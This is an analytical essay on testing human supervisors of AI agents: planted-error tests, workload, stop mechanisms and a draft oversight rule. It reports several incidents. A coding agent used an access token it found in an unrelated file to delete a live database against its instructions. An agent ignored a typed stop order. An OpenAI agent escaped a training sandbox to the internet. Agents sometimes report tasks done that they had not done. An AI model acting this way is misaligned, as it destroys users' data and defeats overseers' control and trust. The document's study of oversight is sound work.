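A very short review is good evidence that no comparison took place, because nobody can compare a supplier's bank details in two seconds. A long review is much weaker evidence that one did. In the programming experiment, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 on those where they didn't, but the longer time included repairing the code. In the approval study, people with the plain log took longer than those with the linked display but approved more unsafe requests.

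Software that treats activity as attention would make the problem worse. Dissanayake and colleagues found that in tasks where participants fixed the defect, they spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% in the other tasks. They may well have been reading or thinking. An office that counted time without typing as inattention might therefore penalise its best checkers.

Opening the evidence is a better proxy, provided the rule names the right evidence. Participants in the programming experiment fixed the defect in 26 of the 35 tasks where they had produced evidence that could reveal it, and in two of the other 36. But a rule that accepted any extra check would have passed 65 of the 71 tasks. The researchers could tell which checks were relevant because they had planted the defects. An accounts office can identify some of the relevant checks in advance because it knows the common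 frauds. For example, if an invoice has new bank details, the software could block the payment until the clerk has opened the supplier's file.

Rejection rates are easy to misread. Users rejected 39% of plans and only 3% of single actions, but this may be because a plan contains more to disagree with. Requiring a minimum rejection rate would encourage the clerk to hold good payments, and people already tend to discount correct advice in some settings. The rate is meaningful only when someone knows which payments were wrong, as in a planted-error test.

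Asking the clerk questions comes closest to measuring what the regulator wants to know. Suppose the software interrupts the clerk after 20 of the day's 600 approvals with a question about the payment. "Did the bank details match?" is a poor choice, because a clerk who always answers yes will nearly always be right. If the software asks for the last three digits of the account number in the supplier's file, a guess has a one in 1,000 chance of being right. But the clerk may soon learn to read only those three digits, so the questions have to vary.

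Some questions should ask about consequences, such as how much the supplier would have received in total if this payment had gone through. In the approval study, the displays with higher comprehension scores also had fewer unsafe approvals. The study compared four groups, so this doesn't establish that a clerk who answers well will catch more errors, but no other proxy on the list measures understanding more directly.

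Gaze is the main proxy for attention in cars, but so far it has been a poor measure of how well people supervise AI agents. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded eye movements with smart glasses and found no pattern that reliably separated tasks where people fixed the defect from those where they missed it. Some differences that appeared across the whole group disappeared or reversed when the researchers compared the same person's successes and failures. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch were no more reliable.

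The study tested how often and how far the eyes moved, whereas the driver rules use gaze to check whether the driver is looking at the road. A camera could similarly check whether the clerk had looked at the supplier's file. But the software already records whether the file is open, which is cheaper and far less intrusive. The extra information from a camera would have to be very valuable to justify filming someone for seven hours a day, and there is no good evidence yet that it is.

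Clicks, time spent and gaze can show that a supervisor was present, or at least that one was absent. A record of opened evidence shows that the supervisor had the chance to notice an error. Only varied questions about the case show whether the supervisor understood it, and even these don't measure what the supervisor then decides. A clerk could give the correct account number, see that it had changed and still approve the payment, just as some drivers on a test track saw the obstacle and hit it anyway.

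## Testing supervisors with planted errors

In a planted-error test, the tester slips known errors into a supervisor's ordinary work and counts how many the supervisor catches. This is the most direct way to find out what a clerk does with a wrong payment. Airports have long used such tests because their screeners look at X-ray images of bags all day and almost never see a real bomb, so their ordinary work shows very little about whether they would notice one.

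### Fictitious bombs in real bags

Threat image projection (TIP) is software that adds an X-ray picture of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically in 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects the bag presses a button, and the software reveals that the threat was fictitious. The screener then has to inspect the bag again without the added picture. If the screener lets the bag through, the software reports the miss.

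Threat image projection (TIP) tests airport screeners by showing them fictitious threats on their X-ray screens. The EU's aviation security rules forbid any hint that a fictitious threat is coming. Screeners log in individually, and the system must be able to store each person's results for at least 12 months. Systems that show a prepared image of a whole bag, instead of adding a threat to the image of a real one, need a library large enough that a screener is unlikely to see the same image twice within 12 months. An airport may count TIP as its screeners' regular image training only if the library has at least 6,000 images of 1,500 different threats.

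Authorities may consider the results when they recertify X-ray screeners, at least every three years. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025), recertification has included a theory test or interview, a standardised image test, and either a practical test or an evaluation of performance on the job since January 2026. Screeners who don't pass within a reasonable time, normally three months, lose the right to screen. In the United States, managers check TIP scores monthly and send anyone below a secret target to remedial training, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the federal audit office, GAO.

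In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues measured the reliability of these scores, using 1.2 million fictitious threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Reliability here means the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects skill instead of luck. It reached 0.7, which is enough to compare groups, after about 100 threats. For decisions about individuals, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 threats on average, while 0.9 took 481.

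A standard formula, which fitted the airport's data well, predicts how reliability grows when a test with reliability *r* becomes *k* times as long:

new reliability = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Doubling a test with a reliability of 0.7 gives 1.4 ÷ 1.7, or 0.82.

Buser and colleagues also compared TIP with covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a real prohibited item past the checkpoint. Screeners with higher TIP scores also did better in the covert tests, so the scores give some indication of how well a screener detects real threats. But screeners caught 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the fictitious ones. TIP is therefore better for ranking screeners than for estimating how many real bombs they would find.

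### Hits, false alarms and d′

The airport's data had no usable count of false alarms, because screeners also stop bags for harmless reasons such as an oversized bottle. Without that count, a screener who stopped every bag would score 100%. A drowsiness warning that stayed on all the time would also score 100% under the EU's test.

Signal detection theory separates four possible outcomes when a clerk checks a payment. If the payment is wrong, holding it is a hit and approving it is a miss. If the payment is correct, holding it is a false alarm and approving it is a correct rejection, because the clerk has rightly rejected the idea that something is wrong.

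The theory assumes that every payment arouses some degree of suspicion. Wrong payments arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap. The clerk holds every payment above a certain level of suspicion, called the criterion. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong and correct payments, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. The table compares four imaginary clerks who each see 597 correct payments a day.

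| Clerk | Wrong payments caught | Correct payments held | Correct payments held per day | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | 10% | 60 | 2.12 |
| B | 60% | 3% | 18 | 2.13 |
| C | 80% | 60% | 358 | 0.59 |
| D, who tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 299 | 0 |

A and C catch the same share of errors, but C does it by holding most of the day's payments. A and B are equally good at telling wrong payments from correct ones, but B is more reluctant to hold a payment. The wholesaler may still prefer A, because B misses twice as many errors. A rule should therefore limit misses and false alarms separately, because A and B would either both pass or both fail a minimum d′.

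### Why rare errors are easy to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which targets appeared in 2% or 50% of images. At 2%, people found a smaller share of the targets but also raised fewer false alarms, which suggests they used a stricter criterion, meaning they needed stronger evidence before reporting a target. *XRIndex*, which presents a test for selecting screeners, likewise concludes that rarity seems to change the criterion but not d′, the ability to tell targets from non-targets.

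Suppose clerk A's figures come from a test in which half the payments are wrong. Back at work, where errors are rare, A becomes more reluctant to hold payments and holds only 1% of correct ones. If d′ stays at 2.12, A catches 42% of the wrong ones. The detection rate measured in the test would be nearly twice the real one.

Planted errors should therefore also be rare. Three a day would raise the share of wrong payments in the clerk's queue from 0.5% to 1%, and the clerk would spend about two minutes checking them.

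Planted errors can also change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to find a letter T among Ls when only 10% of displays contained one. In one part of the experiment, the researchers added 50 extra displays and gave feedback on them. For 50 students, all the extra displays contained a T, and for the other 52, half did. Both groups found more of the ordinary Ts in this part, and false alarms remained rare. Several other remedies for missed targets had failed in earlier studies, including making people wait before answering and using an eye tracker to show them where they hadn't looked.

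An office that plants errors only during an annual test will therefore see its clerks at their best. If it plants them all year, the clerks keep the benefit and the score reflects their normal work. But the benefit may be limited to the kinds of errors planted. When Becker and colleagues had students look for two letters, the improvement depended on how often the planted displays contained each letter. A clerk who regularly sees planted duplicates may get better at spotting duplicates without getting better at spotting a fraudster's bank account.

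### How many errors to plant

Suppose a regulator wants evidence that a clerk catches at least 90% of planted errors. A clerk who catches exactly 90% has a 0.9ⁿ chance of catching *n* in a row. That chance first falls below 5% at *n* = 29, so 29 catches in a row show a rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. Showing a rate of at least 95% with the same confidence takes 59 in a row. A longer test can allow some misses.

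| Misses allowed | Errors needed to show at least 90% | Errors needed to show at least 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 |

At three a day, planting 59 errors takes 20 working days. If the office planted all 59 in one day, almost a tenth of the clerk's queue would be wrong, and the prevalence effect would inflate the result.

These tests are strict. A clerk whose true catch rate is 95% has only a 23% chance of catching 29 errors in a row, and a 41% chance of passing the version that plants 61 errors and allows two misses. A regulator who wants good clerks to pass reliably has to plant more errors or accept a lower standard.

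The arithmetic also works only if the planted errors are a fair sample of the errors that matter. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed the hidden defect in 8% to 75% of cases, depending on the defect. A tester could have produced almost any average in that range by choosing the defects.

### Trials with people who check AI output

Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands was a planted-error test. Other trials show how much the results of such tests depend on the reviewers and on the quality of the planted errors.

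*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review reports that very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

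In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience check an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The researchers had changed some ratings by at least two points on a five-point scale. Reviewers said how much they agreed with each rating. Using their answers to pick the planted error from a pair containing one error and one sound rating would succeed 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

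Dong and colleagues altered 34 ratings but discarded eight as invalid, either because expert opinion was unclear or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. Nearly a quarter of the planted errors were therefore unfit for the test, and a clerk who lost a bonus for missing one like that could fairly object.

Specialists did better in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a 2026 trial in which cardiologists used a language model to assess patients. They usually identified its hallucinations (statements it had made up). These errors were real, which makes the result more relevant to practice. But the cardiologists themselves reported that 6.5% of the model's responses contained a clinically significant hallucination, so this figure leaves out any they missed. A tester who plants errors knows the full number in advance.

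### Designing the invoice test

The office should plant the kinds of error that its agents and suppliers actually produce. It should also plant omissions, which are easy to overlook. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. Seven errors escaped every system, and Litvak had made all seven by deleting information. People may miss different things than AI reviewers do, but a clerk who sees a neat invoice could easily fail to ask for the delivery note.

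The table shows an example of one month's test. The weights reflect how much each kind of error would probably cost. Money sent to a fraudster usually can't be recovered, while an honest supplier will refund a duplicate payment.

| Planted error | How the tester makes it | Weight | Planted | Caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong payee | Replace the supplier's bank details | 10 | 10 | 5 |
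| Duplicate | Submit a paid invoice under a new number | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| Goods never delivered | Remove the delivery note | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| Altered amount | Raise the price above the one in the purchase order | 1 | 25 | 25 |

The clerk caught 54 of 60 errors, or 90%. Weighted by cost, the score is 147 out of 200, or 73.5%. Even the weighted score overstates how well the clerk did, because the clerk missed half of the frauds that could do the most damage. The most expensive kind of error should have its own pass mark. If that mark is 90%, the test needs at least 29 planted errors of that kind.

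The tester should also vary how obvious the errors are. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in scientific papers at several levels, from subtle to blatant, and most AI reviewers found more of the blatant ones. Passing a test that contains only blatant errors is weak evidence that a supervisor would catch a careful forgery.

A planted payment must never leave the firm. The software can attach a hidden label to it, and the last program before the bank can block everything with that label. Immediately after deciding, the clerk learns that the payment was planted, so that nobody rings the supplier to complain. The accounts must exclude the planted payment, and so must the data for any system that learns from past payments. If the tester altered a real invoice, the original has to go back into the queue, because it may also contain an error. Only a few people should have access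 to the planting tool, since anyone who could remove the label could use the test to steal money.

To limit false rejections, the office should count how many held payments were correct. With a limit of 2%, the clerk could hold about 12 correct payments a day. The clerk should also mark what looks wrong, such as the account number, so that a lucky guess doesn't count as a catch. The office could then also tell false alarms from payments held for other reasons, which the airport found difficult to do with stopped bags.

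Neither the employer nor the company that sells the agents should write the errors alone, because both benefit from a high score. In Britain, an outside company, QinetiQ, has supported TIP for cabin bags for over 20 years. At 40 American airports, screeners did worse when a contractor ran covert tests than when local staff ran the same tests, according to GAO. Officials suspected that local staff had trouble keeping the tests secret, and one smaller airport had struggled to find testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise.

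### The clerk, the screen or the whole office

Planted errors can test the clerk or the design of the screen. To test the clerk, the office inserts errors after the agents have finished. To test the screen, it randomly assigns clerks to two designs and compares how many errors they catch. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 80% to 90%, the test needs about 200 planted errors per design. That is too many for one clerk in a month, but a software company with a hundred customers could easily reach that number.

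To test the whole arrangement, an outsider emails false invoices to the office, as a fraudster would. Suppose there are 60 of them. The agents reject 40, automatic checks stop another ten, and the clerk catches seven of the remaining ten. The office has stopped 95% of the false invoices, which is what the wholesaler cares about most. But the clerk has caught only 70% of the ones that got past the earlier checks, and the office would still have stopped 83% of the total if the clerk had approved everything.

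Testing the whole arrangement is also fairer than crediting each catch to one person. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* reports that in X-ray experiments a human ran with AI agents, 59% to 68% of corrections involved at least two participants in making, spotting or fixing the error. But a firm that presents its clerk as a safeguard also needs evidence about the clerk. It should use the overall test to decide whether the office is safe enough, and the other two tests to find out what to repair.

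### When planted errors mislead

Planted errors may differ from those an agent really makes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing output does not reliably catch AI systems' errors, partly because of the patterns in which they occur. For example, an agent that acts on a fraudster's email may update the supplier's file as well as the payment, so a clerk who compares the two finds no mismatch. A tester who plants an error only in the payment would not discover this weakness.

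An office can use occasional deep audits to check whether planted errors are easier to find than real ones. Suppose a clerk checking payments catches 90% of planted errors and finds 36 real ones in a month. If real errors are equally easy to find, there were about 40 in total and the clerk missed about four. Auditors then recheck all the approved payments against bank and supplier records and find 24 missed errors. The clerk caught 36 of 60 real errors, or 60%, so the planted errors were too easy. The tester should add copies of the 24 missed errors to the test.

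Staff may also learn to recognise the test. Earlier research cited by Buser and colleagues found that about a third of the TIP images at an airport looked unrealistic to screeners. Buser and colleagues studied an airport where the average score rose over four years, either because screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images. They advise replacing more of the easy images when the average approaches 90%. A clerk might similarly notice that planted invoices always arrive at ten o'clock or have oddly rounded totals. The tester can check for such clues by asking someone to pick out the planted invoices without looking at the supplier's file or the purchase order. If that person does better than chance, the invoices need rewriting.

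Clerks should know that the office plants errors, but not when or how many. Hiding the whole scheme would be difficult and would damage trust once clerks found out. The office should keep the rate secret because knowing it can affect how hard people check. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer of financial drafts looked up more figures when the researchers told it, truthfully, that errors were more common. That experiment did not involve people, but a clerk who knows there are three planted errors a day might well relax after finding the third.

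The objection that employers will use scores to discipline workers is the hardest to answer, because some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their TIP results. Monthly scores are too noisy to justify rewarding or penalising clerks. A score of 80% on 60 planted errors has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. If ten clerks each catch 80% of errors in the long run, the lowest score in a typical month will be around 72%, and a manager who retrains or dismisses the worst performer every month will be punishing clerks for bad luck. At three planted errors a day, it would take over three months to reach the 214 that the airport needed for a reliability of 0.8, and accounts clerks may need more or fewer.

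Penalties would also encourage clerks to hold too many payments or warn one another about the test. It would be better to show each clerk their own score and give managers only team results. Managers could then treat a low team result first as a sign of too many invoices or a badly designed screen. Because a team average can hide one clerk's poor results, an independent tester could look at individual results over a longer period and tell the employer only when someone's rate is clearly below the minimum.

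## Stopping an agent in time

Supervisors have to notice errors and have enough time to act on them. A clerk who catches nine planted errors in ten cannot prevent a fraud if the bank has already sent the money. In the UN regulation on driver assistance, having enough time to act is a separate requirement called controllability.

### Controllability in a car

UNECE defines controllability as how likely it is that harm can be avoided once a hazard arises. Everything a DCAS does must stay controllable for the driver, even when the system fails, reaches its limits or switches off. The manufacturer has to allow for reaction time so that the driver can step in safely at any moment, including halfway through a lane change. One method suggested in the regulation is to limit how strongly the system can steer, which gives the driver more time to react.

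The regulation also requires that a driver be able to override the system's steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, about what it takes to hold up a five-kilogram bag. The table shows what this and related rules could mean for agents that pay invoices.

| In the car | In the accounts office | What a tester could measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system's actions stay controllable, given the driver's reaction time | A payment waits long enough for the clerk to check and cancel it | Time from the warning until the bank accepts the payment |
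| Overriding the steering takes at most 50 newtons | Cancelling takes one click and no written justification | Steps and seconds needed to cancel |
| The driver can switch the system off at any time, and no other system may automatically keep the car moving | The clerk can stop the agents in the middle of a task, and no other agent picks the task up | Time from pressing "stop" to the last outgoing action |
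| After the driver overrides it by braking, speed control stays off until the driver reactivates it | Agents stay stopped until a person restarts them | Whether any agent resumes by itself |
| If the driver ignores every warning, the car makes a controlled stop | If the clerk doesn't respond, payments stay in the firm | Where the money is when the time runs out |

An inspector can check the 50 newtons with a force gauge, but the regulation gives no reaction time in seconds and no minimum probability of avoiding harm. Assessors must judge controllability mainly from the manufacturer's design. The lack of a fixed reaction time is understandable, because a driver needs longer to deal with a sudden swerve than with a slow drift, but it means two authorities could assume different times for the same car. Firmer figures may follow, since the European Commission presented studies of controllability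 and driver reactiveness to a UNECE task force in July 2025.

### The time budget

A rule for agents could make the reaction time explicit. A supervisor can prevent harm only if:

time from warning to harm > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect

A driver at 120 km/h who takes two seconds to notice, understand and decide, and then brakes hard at 8 m/s², stops after 136 metres. At its original speed the car would cover that distance in 4.1 seconds, so to prevent a crash, a warning about a stationary lorry must come at least 4.1 seconds before the car would reach it.

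Now suppose the wholesaler lets its agents send payments without approval, and software warns the clerk whenever a payment is going to new bank details. The clerk is busy with another invoice and takes three minutes to notice the warning.

| | Payment held for ten minutes | Payment that settles at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time from warning to harm | 10 min | 0 |
| Time to notice the warning | 3 min | 3 min |
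| Time to compare the bank details with the supplier's file | 2 min | 2 min |
| Time to decide | 30 s | 30 s |
| Time for the cancellation to take effect | 30 s | 30 s |
| Time to spare | 4 min | None: the clerk is 6 min late |

Training the clerk or improving the screen would not help the clerk stop the second payment, because even a reaction time of five seconds would be too slow. The firm has to delay such payments or require approval before they go out.

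The ten-minute hold can be too short, because the three minutes the clerk takes to notice is only an average. Suppose the time to notice follows an exponential distribution, with many short delays and a few long ones. The other steps take three minutes, which leaves seven for noticing. The clerk would take longer than that in about 10% of cases (e^(−7/3)). To reduce this to 1%, the firm would have to hold payments for about 17 minutes. A requirement should therefore specify the share of cases in which the supervisor must have enough time.

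The firm also has to decide what happens if the hold runs out before the clerk responds. If the payment then goes out, the clerk's silence counts as approval, even if the clerk was only at lunch. If the firm keeps holding the payment, an honest supplier has to wait for the money, which is usually the smaller harm.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds, according to founder Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in a test environment and had a problem with its login details. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. Railway's system did not require confirmation.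 The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but nothing enforced this rule.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. That was a quick reaction, but ten minutes is 67 times as long as the deletion took. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup.

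Railway later recovered all the data, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API, the interface that programs use to send commands, took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to API deletions, citing the incident as the reason in its *Changelog #0288* (2026).

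Both companies have an interest in how people see the incident. Crane blames Railway for access tokens that nobody could restrict. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but Railway's process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. They agree that one command deleted the volume immediately and that the customer could not undo the deletion.

The new delay changes only the left side of the inequality. With the same agent, mistake and ten-minute reaction, Crane would have had almost two days to spare. Abdelwahab's advice is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". This is better advice than telling supervisors to be more vigilant, because even a vigilant supervisor can't understand an unexpected command and stop it in nine seconds.

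### Ten agents and one clerk

The time to notice also depends on how much other work is waiting. Suppose ten agents each produce 12 actions an hour that a person has to review, and each review takes 45 seconds:

10 agents × 12 actions × 45 seconds = 5,400 seconds of review per hour

Reviewing 120 actions an hour at 45 seconds each takes one and a half full-time people. One clerk can review only 80 an hour, so the queue grows by 40 an hour. After 20 minutes, about 13 actions are waiting, which is ten minutes' work. From then on, a payment with a ten-minute hold goes out before the clerk has opened it. An office that tested its hold at the start of the day would pass, even though the hold could be too short 20 minutes later.

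Hiring only enough people for the average workload is not sufficient either, because work arrives unevenly. The table uses a standard queueing model in which actions arrive at random and some reviews take much longer than others.

| Agents | Clerks | Review work per hour | Share of the clerks' time | Average wait before review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 5,400 s | 150% | Keeps growing |
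| 10 | 2 | 5,400 s | 75% | About 1 min |
| 6 | 1 | 3,240 s | 90% | About 7 min |
| 5 | 1 | 2,700 s | 75% | About 2 min |

A clerk with six agents would be too late to stop more than a third of payments if checking and cancelling each one takes three minutes after the clerk opens it, even though the clerk appears to have six minutes to spare in every hour. Limiting the share of a supervisor's time that is taken up would therefore work better than limiting the number of agents, because some agents may act only once a day. The clerk with 600 invoices and an average of 42 seconds for each is already busy 100% of the time, so every phone call adds to the queue.

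A manager could make the reviews fit the available time by cutting each one to 30 seconds, which brings the total down to exactly 3,600 seconds. The office should run a planted-error test at the new pace before relying on it. It would usually do better to reduce the number of actions that need review, for example by letting software match routine invoices and sending the clerk only the exceptions.

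### Rules for trading software

Financial regulators have dealt with a faster version of this problem. In algorithmic trading, software decides when to buy or sell and at what price, and it can place orders far more quickly than a person can read them. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets out how investment firms must control their algorithmic trading.

Article 12 requires a "kill functionality" that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader behind each order, so it can stop one faulty program without stopping everything. Under Article 16, alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that causes them, and both the trader in charge and an independent risk team must monitor trading in real time. The firm must also regularly test whether people with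 enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, a test that an accounts office would fail if its only trained clerk were away.

The five-second limit applies to the software's alert. Staff must respond "in a timely manner" and the firm must act "as soon as possible", so an inspector can time the alert but has no limit to check the human response against. Even an alert that meets the limit may come too late. A program that places 100 orders a second can place 500 in that time, and the kill function cannot reverse orders that have already become trades.

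Article 15 therefore requires limits that work without a person. The firm's systems must block orders with an abnormal price, value or size, and cap the number of messages sent to the market. They must also count how often a trading strategy has run. After a set number of repeats, the trading system shuts itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The firm chooses this limit, which is a weakness, but an inspector can at least check that it exists and that the system shuts off when it reaches the limit.

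A limit of this kind would have helped a financial company whose accounting agent kept trying to fix a corrupted ledger entry. The agent made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000, and disrupted live transactions. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) relays the case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. The report does not name the company.

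When damage builds up steadily like this, the response time determines its size:

damage = damage per minute × minutes until the stop takes effect

The agent was spending $50,000 an hour, or about $833 a minute. A supervisor who needed six minutes to stop it would have limited the cost to about $5,000. An automatic limit of 100 repeated calls would have stopped it within half a minute, at a cost of about $330.

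Some agents do damage too quickly for even an attentive supervisor to prevent it. In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. The developer has since removed the post, so this is weak evidence of what happened. If the figures are right, someone who stopped the agent after 20 seconds would still have lost more than 9,000 files.

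### When the stop does not work

A fast alert doesn't help much if the response is slow. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent at OpenAI reached the public internet from a sandbox where the company was training it. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the timings from the company's incident report. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent first successfully contacted an outside chatbot, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Staff stopped the run manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

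Detecting and acknowledging the problem took 15 of roughly 162 minutes, and an instant alert would have saved only 12 minutes. A company that reported only its alert times, or counted an acknowledged alert as a response, would look well prepared, so the measurement has to run until the agent's last action.

American politicians want to make kill switches compulsory. Stan describes a bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would let the homeland security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. A rival bill by Senator John Kennedy would leave companies in control of the switch. But OpenAI expected its run to stop automatically, so a duty to have a stop mechanism would not have been enough. An order that California's governor signed two days before the incident is more useful here because it directs officials to check regularly that the switch works.

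Experts also doubt that a switch can reliably shut down a large AI model, which may run in many data centres, some of them outside the company's control. The wholesaler has an easier task because it only needs to cut off the agents' access to the bank.

That cut-off has to work outside the agent. Crane reports that in December 2025 a user of the coding tool Cursor typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A typed instruction works only if the model follows it. A driver who presses the brake pedal overrides the system whatever its software has planned, and the clerk's stop button should likewise block payments in the last program that handles them before the bank.

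### Where to stop

Stopping can also do damage. Cutting a car's steering assistance in the middle of a bend could cause the crash it was meant to prevent, so UNECE requires a DCAS to reduce its assistance gradually after detecting a failure, where that is safe. If the driver is unresponsive on a highway, a car that can propose lane changes must also be able to move to a slower or emergency lane before it stops, when that is safe. Article 14 of the trading rules similarly requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and to test their arrangements every year.

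Stopping an agent can leave a database change half finished. Suppose the agent deletes a supplier's old bank details before entering the new ones. If a clerk presses "stop" between the two steps, the supplier's record has no bank details. The standard solution is a transaction, which groups changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If a transaction is interrupted, the database restores the earlier record. Railway similarly collects changes to a customer's systems in a list that the customer can review. It applies none of them until the customer confirms, so stopping an agent before then leaves nothing to repair.

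Transactions don't help when a task involves separate organisations. If the bank accepts a payment and the agent stops before recording it in the ledger, the invoice still looks unpaid, and another agent may pay it again the next day. The wholesaler can give each payment a unique reference so that its software won't send the same one twice. It can also provide both an emergency stop, which blocks all further payments immediately, and an orderly stop, which lets each agent finish recording its current payment but not start another. After an emergency stop, someone has to compare the ledger with the bank's records before the agents restart.

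Testers should press both buttons at random moments on a busy day, because stopping between tasks is easy. They should then check the ledger and the bank's records themselves, since agents sometimes report completing tasks they haven't completed. As with planted errors, 59 clean stops in a row would show with 95% confidence that the system stops safely at least 95% of the time.

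## A draft requirement for supervising agents, and the objections to it

Planted errors, workload limits and stop tests each cover part of a supervisor's job, and a regulator could combine them in one requirement. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) suggest testing human oversight by performance. Supervisors would monitor an AI system for a set time, and testers would record whether the supervisors detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the decisions they should.

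The usual alternative is a checklist. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 of the AI Act into questions for firms, such as whether more than one person oversees each case. A firm could truthfully answer yes without knowing whether any of those people had ever caught an error. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes a check that an operator can take control at any time, which tests the controls well but gives little information about the operator.

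Two other proposals fall between a checklist and a full test. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose requiring certain features in agents' interfaces, such as a way to interrupt the agent, and having evaluators verify that they work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes measuring detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental load and recovery, "not merely the presence of an approval widget".

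Langer and colleagues set no pass marks. They also warn that tests with people are expensive and may not carry over between workplaces, so they suggest adding them where a checklist gives no clear result. In the draft below, inspectors instead check the controls and records, and people take a test only to show that they detect errors, because no document can establish that.

### The draft

The draft covers the wholesaler whose agents process 600 supplier invoices a day. It places duties on the software company that sells the agents and on the employer, but none on the clerk. All the numbers are illustrative, and the right-hand column lists the evidence a regulator would need to set better ones.

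| Clause | Draft requirement | Evidence that would fix the numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Scope and limits | Agents may prepare supplier payments of up to €20,000. A payment of up to €500 may leave without review if the invoice matches the order and delivery note and the bank details are at least 90 days old. Such payments may not exceed €60,000 a day in total. A clerk reviews all others. | Past losses by size of payment, and the share that firms recovered |
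| 2. Log | The software records the model version, the documents the agents used, the evidence the clerk opened and the clerk's decision. The employer keeps the log for 18 months. | How long firms take to discover wrong payments |
| 3. Detection | In a test before sale, 20 clerks together miss no more than 12 of 200 planted payments to a fraudster. At least 18 of them each catch at least eight of their ten. | The cost of missed frauds, and how many clerks catch without agents |
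| 4. False rejections | The same clerks hold no more than 2% of correct payments. | The cost of rechecking payments and paying suppliers late |
| 5. Workload | Reviews take up no more than 75% of a clerk's time, with a change of task after every 50. | Catch rates at different speeds and at different points in the day |
| 6. Time to stop | An emergency stop blocks all outgoing payments within five seconds, in 299 trials out of 299. Payments that need no review wait 30 minutes before they leave. | How fast losses grow, and how quickly clerks notice alerts |
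| 7. Escalation | If nobody answers an alert, the software warns the clerk again, then calls a second person, then stops the agents. | Response times on ordinary days, including the slowest |
| 8. Safe state | Money stays in the firm, the agents change no records, and only a person can restart them. | Trials that interrupt the agents at random moments |
| 9. Changes | Before a new model goes live, it processes 5,000 past invoices. If its errors are more frequent or of a new kind, the company repeats the test in clauses 3 and 4. | How much catch rates changed after earlier updates |
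| 10. Reporting | The employer reports any loss above €10,000 within three days. The software company reports every quarter on planted errors, real errors, stops and unanswered alerts. | How often serious losses occur, and how soon a regulator could act on a report |

### Why the clauses look like this

The first clause helps the clerk most. Suppose 400 of the 600 payments are small and routine enough to skip review, and average €150 each. If one in 200 of these is wrong, the firm sends out about €300 a day in error, some of which it will recover. The clerk then has only 200 payments to review and can spend 90 seconds on each. That takes five hours of a seven-hour day, or 71%, which is within the limit in clause 5.

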